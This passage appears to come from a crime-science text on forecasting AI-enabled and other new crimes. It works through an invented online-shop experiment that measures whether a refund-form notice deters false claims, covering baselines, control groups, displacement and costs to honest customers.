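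*The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* defines future crime roughly as the emergence of a new way of committing crime on a significant scale. A new crime in this sense is usually an old one committed by a new method. Legislators can't help much at the start, because people have to know about a harmful act before anyone will outlaw it.

One approach is to gather experts to rank possible crimes. Greatrix's *AI enabled future crime* describes an exercise at UCL in which people from universities, companies, the police and government ranked 20 crimes that AI could make possible, and put fake audio and video first. Gómez-Quintero, Johnson and colleagues, in *A scoping study of crime facilitated by the metaverse*, used a more structured method, the nominal group technique, in which participants usually write down their ideas separately before discussing and ranking them. This keeps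 the most confident speaker from setting the agenda.

The experts at UCL got the broad category right, but their ratings did not directly measure how many people would be tempted, which matters a great deal for offences that anyone with a phone can commit. NGM's *AI-enabled future crime* explains that the study rated crimes by harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. Harm corresponds to *h* in the expression above, achievability partly to *s*, and profit to one of the reasons for making an attempt. The profit rating does not cover other motives, such as a pupil wanting a laugh or a man wanting revenge.

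Crime scripts can make this kind of forecasting more specific. When a new product appears, a defender can check an existing script for steps the product makes easier. For example, if a video generator can respond convincingly during a live call, an insurer can no longer rely on an adjuster asking the customer to move the camera. The insurer could hire testers to try this before dishonest customers do. It would also know in advance that it could still ask customers to post the damaged part.

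These forecasts can overestimate or underestimate crime, and acting on every one would burden honest people with precautions against crimes that never happen. A compromise that takes few resources is to prepare the measure, decide in advance how many cases would justify using it, and start tracking cases.

### Testing a measure

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether adding the notice "We may ask you to return the item" to its refund form would reduce false claims. It first needs a baseline from before the change, such as several months of refund claims per 1,000 orders. If the test will run through a Christmas rush, the baseline should include one too.

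It also needs a comparison group. The shop can show the notice to a random half of its customers, so that a bad batch of lamps or a careless courier affects both halves alike. Suppose that both groups made 20 claims per 1,000 orders beforehand. During the test, customers without the notice make 21 and customers with it make 17. The effect is

(17 − 20) − (21 − 20) = −4 claims per 1,000 orders.

With about 18,000 orders in each group, the shop would have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size. If customers talk to each other, some who didn't get the notice may hear about it and behave more honestly too, which would make the test understate the effect.

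Image abuse is harder to count because adults never hear about many of the cases. A district could assign schools at random to adopt its response plan early or late, and survey pupils anonymously before and after. If it relied only on official reports, it could drop a measure that worked, because a school that encourages pupils to come forward may receive more reports even as the number of fakes falls.

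A displacement check has to cover where offenders would most plausibly go, and the last column of the script table lists candidates. For the shop, these include claims that a parcel never arrived. If such claims rose by 1 per 1,000 orders among customers who saw the notice and stayed level among the rest, the shop should subtract that rise from the gain. It should also ask other sellers on the same marketplace whether their claims rose, although one shop's customers may be too few to cause a noticeable increase there.

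The shop still doesn't know whether the missing claims were false. To find out, it could ask a random sample of claimants in both groups to send the item back at the shop's expense. If 10 percent of claims are false without the notice and 3 percent with it, about 190 returns in each group would be enough to detect that difference, though some honest claimants won't bother to reply.

| Claims per 1,000 orders | Without notice | With notice | Difference |
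|---|---|---|---|
| False | 2.1 | 0.5 | −1.6 |
| Honest | 18.9 | 16.5 | −2.4 |
| Total | 21 | 17 | −4 |

In this invented example, the notice deterred most of the cheats, but 60 percent of the fall in claims came from people whose goods had arrived broken. At $40 a lamp, the shop saved $64 in false refunds per 1,000 orders, while honest customers missed out on $96 in refunds they were owed. If one extra false claim for a missing parcel also cost the shop $40, its net saving on false refunds was $24.

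For new police technology, Johnson and Kate Bowers likewise want evidence on cost and public reaction as well as on crime. Farrell and Tilley (2020), in *Elegant security*, go further, proposing that security measures should ideally be ethical, unobtrusive and either easy to use or the default. The shop's notice isn't easy to comply with, because a customer with a broken lamp may expect to spend an afternoon finding a box and queuing at the post office. The shop could change the wording to "We may collect the item from your door, free of charge" and run the test again. Honest customers would then have much less reason to give up, while dishonest ones would still risk having to produce an undamaged lamp.
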